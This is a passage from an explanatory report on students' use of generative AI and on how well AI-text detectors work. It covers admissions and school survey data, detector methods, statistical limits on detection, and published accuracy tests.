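| 2025 | 56.1% | 29.4% |

If the detector's error rate has not changed, wrongly flagged essays account for only about one of the 56 percentage points in 2025. But that rate depended on the strict setting. When the researchers also counted essays that GPTZero labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing, at any confidence level, it wrongly flagged between 4.7% and 6.8% of the earlier applicants.

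The true share of AI users is probably higher than 56%, because the strict setting leaves out applicants who used AI for only part of an essay. The researchers couldn't measure false negatives, because nobody knows which of the later essays AI wrote. GPTZero gave them free access, which calls for some caution, but when they repeated the analysis with a competing detector, Pangram, it still flagged 46% of applicants in 2025. People's own writing may also have changed since 2022, as they read more AI text and pick up its habits. This is harder to rule out, because the check on old essays can't detect false positives caused by such a change.

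The essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, but the programme admitted AI users less often. Isley and colleagues compared applicants who were similar on about 400 characteristics, including grades, test scores, work experience and recommendations. Each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission. The typical AI user submitted 2.3 such essays, which corresponds to a drop of about 3.5 points. When the researchers also compared essays of similar quality, the drop grew to about 6 points, because better writing had offset part of the penalty.

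These estimates cover only 2023 and 2024, because the programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the early results. They also can't prove that AI use caused the rejections. Applicants who cared less about the programme might have been both more likely to use AI and less convincing in other ways.

The admissions office had not run the essays through a detector, so the researchers tested whether its staff could recognise AI writing unaided. Five staff members read up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written, and rated how likely each was to be AI's work. Given one essay of each kind, they would have rated the AI essay as the more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for writing quality and GPTZero's classification. Of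 the essays they rated as probably AI, GPTZero had classed about a third as human-written. Some honest applicants were probably marked down, without being told, because staff wrongly suspected them of using AI.

The results look very different from what applicants admit. Isley and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 30% of college applicants said they had used generative AI to help with their personal essays. A fifth of those, or 6% of all respondents, said they had used it to produce a final draft. The survey covered applicants to college, not to a master's programme, so the difference doesn't measure lying, but it is a good reason not to treat self-reports as the upper limit.

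In the admissions study, a clear ban and a signature did not stop most applicants. The 56% figure is more relevant to coursework that counts towards a qualification, which students also write largely out of sight and then sign as their own. It can't be applied to ninth-grade homework, which is shorter and has less depending on it.

### What students and teachers know about the rules

School students often don't know their school's rules on AI. In Common Sense Media's survey, 33% said their school allowed AI and they understood the rules, 23% said it was banned, and 9% thought there were no rules. The other 35% either didn't understand the rules or weren't sure what they were. More than a quarter said rules varied a lot between teachers.

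Whether students and teachers say AI is permitted depends heavily on how the question is asked. K-12 Dive reported that 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers told RAND that their schools permitted AI for homework. Students could also answer that it depended on the teacher, and a school may allow AI in lessons but not for homework. A higher share of teachers, 46%, told the Center for Democracy & Technology that AI was generally permitted in 2024–25, up from 36% a year earlier, according to MeriTalk SLG.

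Blocking AI on school equipment has a limited effect on students who already use it. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% told Common Sense Media that they had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those said they had switched to a personal device. These figures support the main objection to the Los Angeles filter, although the survey can't show how many students the blocks discouraged from using AI at all.

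Many teachers are unsure of the rules too. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 American teachers in late April and early May 2026. Only 33% said their school had a formal policy on student use of AI, and 44% said it provided training. Fifty-two percent said their school had offered no guidance on AI in the classroom or that they weren't sure what the guidance was. The sample includes teachers of very young children, whose schools may have seen less need for a policy, so the figures for high schools could be better.

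Educators and students also disagree about how much students are taught about AI. Education Week found around the start of 2026 that nearly 8 in 10 educators believed high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. A few months later, only 27% of teenagers surveyed by Common Sense Media said a teacher had ever discussed what AI is or how it works. Both findings could be accurate, since a district can offer a lesson that most of its students never take, and students may forget one they did take.

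Survey results also depend on how the question describes the discussion. In that survey, 44% of teenagers said a teacher had discussed in class when they should and shouldn't use AI. But when SSRS (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for the same organisation in March, three-quarters said their school had discussed what they could use AI for. An assembly or a letter home might count as the school discussing the rules, but it wouldn't tell students what a teacher allows on a particular essay.

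### How teachers respond to suspected AI work

In the Ipsos survey, 57% of teachers agreed that AI was making it harder to assess what students know. To adapt, 39% now required more handwritten work, and 39% required more work to be done in class. Only 13% had redesigned assignments so that students could use AI or were expected to. Together, the two surveys suggest that students' use of AI is much more common than teacher-led use, especially since 56% of teachers said their students didn't use AI in the classroom on any day in an average week.

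AI detectors are common in schools, but the exact share of teachers who use them is unclear. *More Teachers Are Using AI-Detection Tools* (Prothero, 2024) reported that a majority of teachers had used one. NPR's *Teachers Are Using Software To See If Students Used AI* (2025) reported that more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had done so in 2024–25. Both figures come from the Center for Democracy & Technology. Use may have declined, but more teachers will also say yes when asked if they have ever used a detector than when asked about a single year.

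Teachers have modest confidence in AI detection software. Ipsos found that 4% considered it very reliable and 32% somewhat reliable, while 21% thought it unreliable and 42% had never used it. Among those with an opinion on its reliability, 13% relied on it a lot to decide whether work was a student's own, 38% relied on it a little, and 48% did not rely on it at all. Yet 64% of all teachers wanted their school or district to provide it free, perhaps because they have a real problem and few schools have offered them any other way to deal with it.

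Some districts try to limit the use of detector results. Sherri Wilson, director of innovative learning for the Broward school district in Florida, told NPR that Turnitin's tool helps with "conversation and feedback, not grading". A student whose work received a high AI-detection score may not see the conversation as feedback.

### Students' fear of accusation

In RAND's survey, 64% of high school students said they worried about being accused of using AI to cheat. That includes both students who fear a false accusation and students who fear getting caught.

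*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) uses forum posts instead of survey responses. It covers 3,789 posts about AI in education from the two years after ChatGPT's release, taken from five forums on Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms. The researchers compared GPT-4's labels with their own on a sample, then used GPT-4 to label each post by topic and emotion.

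Detectors came up in 32% of posts in the student forums and 20% in the teacher forum. Across all the forums, 77% of posts about detectors expressed a negative emotion, compared with 63% of other posts. The difference was 19 percentage points among students and 10 among teachers.

Individual stories explain some of the fear. One student wrote that a teacher had asked ChatGPT whether it wrote the student's essay, and it had answered yes. A chatbot cannot reliably identify text it wrote, but the student still had to explain the technology to several teachers and school board members. Another person, whose teacher did not believe them even after seeing the essay's version history, asked, "How can I prove my innocence?" Some posts described the opposite injustice, in which AI use went undetected. One student claimed to have used ChatGPT for about three essays in a row without getting a bad grade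 or raising suspicion.

Gaba and De Cristofaro's data can't support their conclusion that the use of detectors creates measurable emotional harm. People are more likely to post when they have been accused than when nothing has happened, and accused students would probably sound angry or frightened whatever evidence the teacher had used. Nobody can check whether these students were innocent. The student forums also supplied only 204 of the posts, so the 32% amounts to about 65 posts, all from before 2025.

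The posts are useful for identifying what can go wrong, such as a teacher misunderstanding the software or dismissing a student's drafts, but they can't show how often either happens. To find that out, a school would have to record every accusation its teachers make, including the ones they later drop.

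## What a finished text can and cannot reveal about its author

A student might write a paragraph alone, copy it from a chatbot, or rework a chatbot's draft until it sounds natural. The finished paragraph contains no record of which happened. An AI detector has to infer the source from the words, and its chances of success depend on how much human and AI writing overlap.

### How detectors produce a score

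Several early detectors relied on how predictable a text is. A language model, the program inside a chatbot, gives a probability to every word that could come next. After "The school day should start", it might give "later" a probability of one half and "underwater" almost none. Chatbots choose words that their own model gives a high probability, so other language models tend to give those words a high probability too. People choose unlikely words more often.

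The usual measure of a text's predictability is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a language model gave to the words in the text. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Those words were about as hard to predict as a choice between four equally likely ones. Low perplexity counts as evidence of AI writing.

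Perplexity also depends on the student's prompt, which isn't available to the detector. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, had GPT-4 write a few sentences about an astrophysicist who is a capybara, a large rodent. Capybaras and astrophysics rarely appear together in writing, so GPT-4's passage had a higher perplexity than typical human writing.

Their program, Binoculars, deals with this by comparing two similar language models. It divides how unlikely the actual words are by how unlikely one model rates the words the other would have predicted at the same points. A strange topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low when AI wrote the text. Human writing averages about 1, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so the program correctly flagged it as AI-written.

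The US Constitution scored 0.76, so Binoculars would flag it as well. It appears so often in training data that language models can predict nearly every word. Hans and colleagues explain that the score estimates whether a similar language model could have produced the text, not whether one did.

Other detectors use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company trained one. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common. For some of these, they had a language model write a matching text, for example by asking it for a title for a student's essay and then for an essay with that title. Because the two essays share a subject, the classifier has to rely on differences in the writing. They then ran the classifier on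 more of the human documents and retrained it on the ones it wrongly flagged as AI-written, along with matching AI texts.

A classifier can also learn something irrelevant that happens to separate its examples. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors built from 30 measurable features of a text, such as vocabulary and repetition. The detectors did well on texts from the collection they were trained on and much worse on texts from elsewhere. The most important features also differed between the two collections, one of which took much of its human writing from old fiction and the other from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. These detectors were simpler than Pangram's, so the result doesn't show that commercial detectors fail on school essays, but it is a reason to test them there.

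Since 2026, teachers can also ask a leading chatbot whether a text is AI-written. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the newest models match specialised detectors at telling human from AI prose. One of the researchers works for Pangram. On the same test, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. A student whose teacher asked ChatGPT about an essay in the first years after its release was therefore right to object, but that objection would be weaker against a current model.

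### Watermarks and why they need the AI company

An AI company can make its text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one well-known design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the division depends on the preceding word. The chatbot picks green words slightly more often when several words would do. If half of all words are green at any point, a 200-word passage by a person should contain about 100 green words. A passage with 140 would be very strong evidence of the watermark, because the chance of getting that many by luck is less than one in ten million.

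A watermark is much better evidence than style, because a person has no reason to favour the words on its secret list. But the company has to add it while its model is writing, so a school can't add one afterwards, and anyone checking for it needs the key or a checking service. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that all the major providers would have to use watermarks, since otherwise a student could use a chatbot without one.

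A student could also have another program reword the text. When Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly reworded watermarked passages from older models this way, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false-positive rate. Watermarks are also weak in short answers and code, where there are few equally good words to choose between. Finding a watermark is useful evidence, but a teacher can conclude very little from not finding one.

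### The limit on every detector

Without a watermark, a detector depends entirely on differences between how people and AI write. Statisticians measure the difference between two sources by their total variation distance. Here, that is half the sum, over every possible text, of the size of the difference between the probability that a person writes it and the probability that AI does. The distance ranges from 0, when the two sources produce every text equally often, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

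Imagine an assignment with only three possible answers.

| Text | Probability from a student | Probability from AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Polished | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The differences add up to 1, so the total variation distance is 0.5. Suppose that half the answers come from students and half from AI (equal priors). The best possible detector picks the likelier source for each text. It labels rough answers human and polished ones AI, but it can only guess at the ordinary ones, which are equally likely to come from either source.

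If it labels the ordinary answers human, it wrongly flags 10% of students' work and misses 40% of AI's, for an average error of 25%. If it labels them AI, the figures are reversed, and the average is still 25%. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the general rule, which is standard in statistics:

smallest possible average error = ½ × (1 − total variation distance)

The lowest possible error rate here is ½ × (1 − 0.5), or 25%. More computing power or training data could bring a poor detector closer to this figure, but no detector could go below it, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do better.

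The average gives both mistakes equal weight, but a school shouldn't. Flagging only the polished answers wrongly accuses one honest student in ten, and flagging the ordinary ones too raises that to four in ten. Students sometimes write each of the three texts themselves, so the only way to accuse no honest student in this example is to flag nothing.

Nobody can fill in such a table for real essays, because there are too many possible texts. Human writing also has no single set of probabilities. As Schnell notes, a schoolchild in an exam writes differently from a novelist on a fifteenth revision, and AI writing varies with the model and the prompt. A detector that separates chatbot prose from published novels well may be much less accurate on formulaic five-paragraph essays.

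### The pessimistic and optimistic results

Sadasivan and colleagues used the total variation distance between AI and human text to argue that reliable detection will become harder. If this distance is D, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human text is at most ½ + D − D²/2. At a distance of 0.1, this limit is about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector's catch rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most D, so a school can catch 90% of AI essays while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if D is at least 0.89.

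The formula is sound, but the prediction also depends on the assumption that better models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with small artificial examples and with GPT-2, a family of models from 2019 whose larger versions came closer to human text. They acknowledged that the true distance between human and machine text is extremely hard to estimate.

The assumption hasn't held so far for unedited chatbot text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the best detectors caught 97% of fully AI-written texts while flagging about 0.01% of English human ones. By the same rule, the distance for that mixture of texts must have been at least about 0.97. One likely reason is that companies train chatbots to give helpful answers in a consistent style, not just to imitate the average writer. The theory is more worrying for edited text, because a student who rewrites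 a chatbot's answer in their own style, as many teenagers say they do, probably moves it closer to human writing.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by considering more text. If the two sources differ at all, a detector can become as accurate as you like, given enough samples from the same source. In the three-text example, the smallest average error is 25% with one answer, 17.5% with two independent answers from the same source, and about 9% with four.

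A detector needs more text to tell the sources apart as they become more alike. Halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Sentences about the same subject provide partly overlapping evidence, so a detector needs more of them than it would if they were unrelated.

The two results are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues considered a single text as the distance between human and AI writing shrinks, while Chakraborty and colleagues kept that distance fixed and added text. Both groups agree that detection is impossible when the distance is zero, and that a small distance makes a single short text hard to classify.

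The optimistic result is more useful for a social media account than for a school, because an account may have hundreds of posts, all by the same person or bot, while a teacher usually has one essay. Adding the student's other essays helps only if they all came from the same source, and a student who used a chatbot once would have one AI essay among many they wrote themselves. Longer essays do help, which is a good reason for detectors to reject very short ones.

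### From an error rate to an innocent student

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if few students use AI. Suppose a school checks 2,000 essays in a year. AI wrote 200 of them (a base rate of 10%), and the detector catches 80% of those. The table compares false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. The lower rate is close to Turnitin's stated rate for whole documents, which Pudasaini and colleagues report as below 1%.

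| False-positive rate | AI essays flagged (of 200) | Human essays flagged (of 1,800) | Share of flagged essays that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 | 18 | 10% |
| 5% | 160 | 90 | 36% |

The detector misses 40 AI essays in both cases, but at the higher error rate of 5%, more than a third of the students it flags are innocent.

Any school can use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that a flagged essay is AI-written. The base rate times the share of AI essays that the detector catches gives the share of all essays that are correctly flagged. The share of essays written by humans times the false-positive rate gives the share that are wrongly flagged. The chance is the first share divided by the sum of the two. If 10% of essays are AI-written and the detector catches 80% of them with a 1% false-positive rate, this is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.009), or about 90%.

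The chance that a flagged essay was written by AI depends on how many of the essays AI wrote, as well as on the detector. If AI had written only 20 of the 2,000 essays, the detector with the 1% false-positive rate would flag 16 of them and about 20 human ones, so a flagged student would more likely be innocent than guilty. If AI had written half the essays, the detector would flag 800 correctly and 10 wrongly. A school can't tell from surveys which of these situations it is in.

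Bayes' rule shows how to combine a detector's result with what a teacher may know about the particular student. If a detector flags 80% of AI essays and 1% of human ones, a flag multiplies the odds of AI writing by 80. For an average essay in this school, the odds rise from 1:9 to 80:9. If the teacher watched the student draft most of the essay in class and put the odds beforehand at 1:999, a flag raises them to 80:999, which is about a 7% chance of AI writing.

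This calculation goes wrong if the teacher counts the same evidence twice. A teacher who runs the detector only on suspiciously smooth essays may well be checking a group with more AI writing in it. But among essays students wrote themselves, the smooth ones are also those the detector is most likely to mistake for AI writing, so a flag adds less evidence than the detector's error rate suggests.

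### One student over a year

Each piece of work a student submits is another chance for a detector to flag it falsely. Suppose an honest student submits 20 essays a year to a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through the year without a flag is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

Independence means that a flag on one essay makes a flag on the next no more likely. The assumption may be wrong, because a student's habits of style carry over from essay to essay. In the most extreme case, a detector would flag every essay by one honest student in a hundred and none by the others. Its error rate would still be 1%, but that one student would get 20 false flags a year. This would be worse than 20 students getting one each, since teachers would probably read repeated flags as confirmation of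 AI use.

Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran 91 human-written essays through seven detectors, which were far less accurate than today's best. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been independent, all seven should have flagged no more than about three of the same essays. A second detector is therefore a poor check on the first, because both may react to the same feature of the writing.

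That experiment compared detectors on the same essay and didn't compare one student's essays with each other. The admissions study by Isley and colleagues comes closer to answering the second question, because each applicant wrote several essays. Among those who applied before ChatGPT was released, the false flags were spread across applicants roughly as they would be if the errors were independent. The 18% figure may therefore be reasonable for some detectors, but a school shouldn't assume that the risk is the same for every student.

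### From "98% AI" to a broken rule

The meaning of "98% AI" depends on the detector. Turnitin's score is a share of the text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) also used a share, scoring each book by the proportion of its passages that Pangram did not label as human. An earlier version of Pangram instead gave each segment a probability and used these probabilities to calculate an overall confidence score and a label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

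A detector's percentages are not an independent measurement of how much of a text AI wrote. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) makes this point about the percentages from its own trials of Pangram, which it treats only as the detector's outputs. To work out from a score the chance that AI wrote an essay, a teacher would also need an estimate of how common AI-written essays are in that class.

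Schnell separates four claims that a percentage makes it easy to run together:

1. The text resembles AI writing.
2. The text came from AI.
3. This student used AI to produce it.
4. The student broke a rule.

A persuasive essay on whether the school day should start later may resemble AI writing only because the student learned to write every paragraph to the same formula. If the wording did come from AI, a partner in a group project may have supplied it without telling the student. If the student did use a chatbot, the teacher may have set the essay at Level 3 of the AI Assessment Scale, which allows AI drafting. A teacher therefore needs separate evidence that AI produced the wording, that the student used AI, and that this use broke the rules.

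A detector score of "98% AI" means that a text resembles AI-generated writing. The score may be good evidence that AI generated the text if someone has tested the detector on similar essays, but it doesn't show what the student did or what the assignment's rules allowed. To find that out, a teacher has to look beyond the text, for example at drafts or at the student's answers to questions.

Some models can now identify who wrote a text, but only if that person has published a lot. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 unpublished reviews of scientific papers. Success depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the writers of 91 stories by unknown authors. Most fourteen-year-olds are also unknown as authors, so a model is unlikely to identify them from their writing.

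The second claim also depends on what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues judge ideas and prose separately, because a student may write up a chatbot's ideas in their own words or have a chatbot polish their own ideas. They count human text as AI prose if a language model has edited it even lightly. In one of their collections, the lightest edits typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing. Detectors using these two definitions can therefore label the same lightly corrected essay differently without either making a technical error. A school that permits spelling and grammar help needs to know which definition its software uses before it can interpret a flag.

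Schnell's own paper would be hard to label as human or AI writing. He chose the question, and GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures and wrote parts of the early drafts. He then rewrote most sections, corrected mistakes in the mathematics, and had two AI models criticise the result before he submitted it. Readers know this only because he recorded and described the process. No detector could have worked it out from the published text.

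## Tests of AI detectors and human readers

To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers need texts whose origin they know. They usually collect human writing from before ChatGPT's release, have chatbots write comparable texts, and count how many of each the detector misclassifies. Detectors have become much better at this test since 2023. But the test is easier than the task schools need detectors to do, because it usually leaves out work that a student and a chatbot wrote together.

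### How far the best detectors have improved

Early detectors did badly. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023, reporting that it caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In the same year, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools on 54 pieces of academic writing in English. Turnitin gave them access to its detector. No tool reached 80% accuracy, and the tools mistook AI writing for human writing more often than the reverse.

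By 2025 the best detectors far outperformed the rest. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on 1,992 human passages and an equal number from each of four chatbots. The passages covered news, blogs, novels, CVs, and product and restaurant reviews. The results below use a cut-off in the middle of each detector's scale.

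| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95% | 0.5–2% |

The open-source detector identified nearly all the AI writing only because it labeled almost everything as AI. Teachers can't assume that the first free tool they find in a search performs like the best paid ones.

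Later tests support the result for Pangram. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran 495 passages by 99 established authors through the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 passages of fiction. When chatbots wrote on similar topics from a simple request, the three detectors failed to flag the text in only 3 of 891 checks.

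*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a newer version, Pangram 4, on web pages from a control period, which the study treated as human writing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on the abstracts of scientific papers from before ChatGPT. Desai and colleagues drew on many public collections.

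| Test | Human writing | Number of texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | News, blogs, reviews, novels, CVs | 1,992 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction, scientific papers | 495 | 0 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Web pages | 20,100 | 2 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Scientific abstracts | 5,000 | 1 |
| Desai and colleagues | Several kinds, including student essays | 9,687 | 0 |

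Across these tests, the detector made three mistakes in about 37,000 texts, although the tests used different versions of the product. The claim that all detectors are little better than a coin toss is based on old evidence.

However, these figures may overstate Pangram's accuracy in schools. Most of the texts are by adults who write for publication, and only the collection by Desai and colleagues deliberately includes student essays. The companies may also have trained their detectors on the old public texts. If so, the test partly measures memorization, and a ninth-grader's new essay would be harder to classify.

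### How to read a company's accuracy claim

In their 2024 report on Pangram, Emi and Spero put their own product's accuracy at 99% and said that no commercial rival reached 95%. They reported that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.2% of human texts. A year later Jabarian and Imas measured 0.1% for Originality.ai's product, and in 2026 Epoch AI measured 4%. These three figures could all be correct, because an error rate applies only to the version of the detector, the setting and the collection of texts used in the test. Companies choose all of these when they test their own products.

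Pangram now reports about one false positive in 10,000 human texts. Nakajima and Mizuno found a single false positive in 5,000 abstracts. That is consistent with Pangram's figure, but with so few errors, the true rate for such abstracts could plausibly be as high as one in 900.

Smaller tests can be even less informative. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, Pangram and GPTZero correctly sorted 200 human and 200 AI texts. A company could truthfully advertise this as 100% accuracy, but as a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on a sample could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 divided by the sample size. For 200 human texts, that is 1.5%, or 15 wrongly flagged essays in every 1,000 written by humans.

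A Turnitin vice-president said in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) that the company tests its detector to keep false positives below 1% and accepts that it will miss some AI writing as a result. The article covers a study by Lucky Atamhenwan, of Central Queensland University, who ran 81 sample essays through the software. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human ones. That result is consistent with the company's figure, but the sample is far too small to confirm it.

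Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution choose a detector by first setting a "policy cap", the largest share of human work it is willing to flag wrongly, and then comparing how much AI writing each product catches within that limit. A cap of 0.5% made little difference to Pangram's catch rate, but the other products caught less under stringent caps. For education they recommend a strict cap, even though more AI writing will get through. They expect their results to go out of date and want regular public audits.

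### What happens when a new model comes out

Detectors are trained on the writing of existing chatbots, so they can miss text from a new one. Nakajima and Mizuno tested this with 4,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. They had each abstract rewritten by 23 model versions that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. They then trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

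A detector trained on one version of an AI model caught nearly all of that version's rewrites. A detector trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. But it caught just 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by the newest model in the study, an open model from Meta.

Detectors trained on newer versions of a model can also fail on older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites. Vocabulary is the likely reason, since a detector trained on one version did worse on another the more their word frequencies differed. Accuracy can therefore hold up through several releases and then collapse with the next one, so schools can't plan for a steady decline.

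Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors on each abstract and counted it as AI-written if any of them flagged it. This caught nearly all the AI rewrites but wrongly flagged 12% of the human abstracts, because each detector added its own mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of the rewrites by the newest model.

Pangram had a similar trade-off. It wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000, but the share of rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 80% for Meta's newest model. This share also varied by field.

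| Field | AI-rewritten abstracts that Pangram labelled fully human |
|---|---|
| Health sciences | 45% |
| Life sciences | 33% |
| Physical sciences | 31% |
| Social sciences | 27% |

These rates are far worse than in Epoch AI's test, even though both used Pangram 3.3.2. This is probably partly because the chatbots here rewrote a person's abstract and kept its content, while Epoch AI's wrote from a few words. The two tests also used different models and lengths of text. A flag from Pangram was strong evidence in both tests that AI had produced the wording, but the absence of a flag was weak evidence that it hadn't, at least for rewritten text.

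Pangram retired that version at the end of September 2026, just after Nakajima and Mizuno finished testing it. Published figures will often apply to a version that schools can no longer use.

Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, trained detectors on essays that OpenAI's models wrote in response to two GRE questions. Detectors trained on essays from GPT-4 and closely related models worked well across that group but did poorly on GPT-5's essays. Training on essays from all the models solved the problem for those models, but not for future ones.

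This is unfair in a school, because two students can break the same rule in the same way and the software may catch only the one who used a chatbot it already recognizes.

### Mixed human and AI writing

The main weakness of detectors for schools is in handling writing that is partly the student's and partly AI-generated. A student may ask a chatbot to fix the grammar, smooth a paragraph or turn notes into prose, and a detector can't take into account which of these uses the assignment allows.

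Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, tested detectors on essays with eight levels of AI help. They started from 916 human essays, including 75 by American students in grades 6 to 12. At the lightest level, AI made small corrections to a student's essay. At higher levels, it rewrote the essay freely, then wrote one from a summary of the student's points, and later wrote one from the assignment question alone. At the last two levels, another program reworded AI-written essays.

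They then treated a school's policy as a point on this scale dividing acceptable from unacceptable work, and set four research detectors to flag 5% of the acceptable work. If the school accepted only fully human essays, the detectors caught between 57% and 91% of the rest. If it also accepted student essays that AI had corrected or rewritten, they caught only 22% to 55% of the unacceptable essays. Acceptable edited essays and unacceptable AI essays often got similar scores, so no cut-off score could separate them well.

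Under the more permissive policy, the three detectors that Gehring and Paaßen had not trained themselves caught only 9% to 31% of the offending texts in the school essay collection, less than in either of the other two collections. But the sample of 75 human essays is small, and the study left out the leading commercial products, so we can't infer from it how Pangram or Turnitin would do on the same essays.

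#### Rules that allow polishing only

Commercial detectors have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, studied a rule that some scientific conferences set and many schools will recognise. Reviewers may use AI to polish the wording of their reports on other people's papers, but not to supply the content. The reports average about 350 words, roughly the length of a short school essay.

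The researchers took reports from 2017 or earlier and had several chatbots improve the grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the meaning. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reports as AI writing, and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. At these rates, a school that allowed polishing but acted on the labels would wrongly accuse about 30 students for every 1,000 polished essays.

Both products also have a "mixed" label, and much depends on what a school does with it.

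| | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Polished reports labelled AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Labelled mixed | about 22% | about 86% |
| Labelled human | 74.7% | 10.5% |

A school that permits polishing but treats "mixed" as suspicious would question a quarter of these writers with Pangram and nine in ten with GPTZero. Isley and colleagues also saw false positives rise when they counted mixed labels on old admissions essays. If a school bans all AI help, Pangram would pass three-quarters of the polished work as human.

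Grammarly-style corrections did not noticeably raise the error rate, so a student who accepts only spelling and grammar suggestions probably has less to fear. But when a chatbot had expanded a person's own main points into a report, Pangram labelled 93% of the reports as AI writing. The label fairly describes the prose, but it doesn't mean the person contributed nothing.

Saha and colleagues also found that chatbots sometimes added new content when asked only to polish a draft. This happened more often when the request did not tell the chatbot to preserve the content, or gave a word limit longer than the draft. A student who asks a chatbot to improve a 400-word draft for a 600-word assignment could therefore receive unrequested new arguments and hand them in, believing that they had followed the rule.

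#### Edited abstracts in four subjects

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, reported much higher flag rates. They collected 642 published abstracts in four subjects, half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash revise each one. They counted a text as flagged if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for the newer abstracts.

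| Subject | Originals flagged by Pangram | Originals flagged by GPTZero | AI-edited versions flagged by Pangram | AI-edited versions flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% | 69.9% | 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% | 92.4% | 58.2% |
| All four | 14.9% | 8.9% | 80.1% | 48.5% |

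Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors penalize acceptable editing and that a score should never be the only evidence of misconduct.

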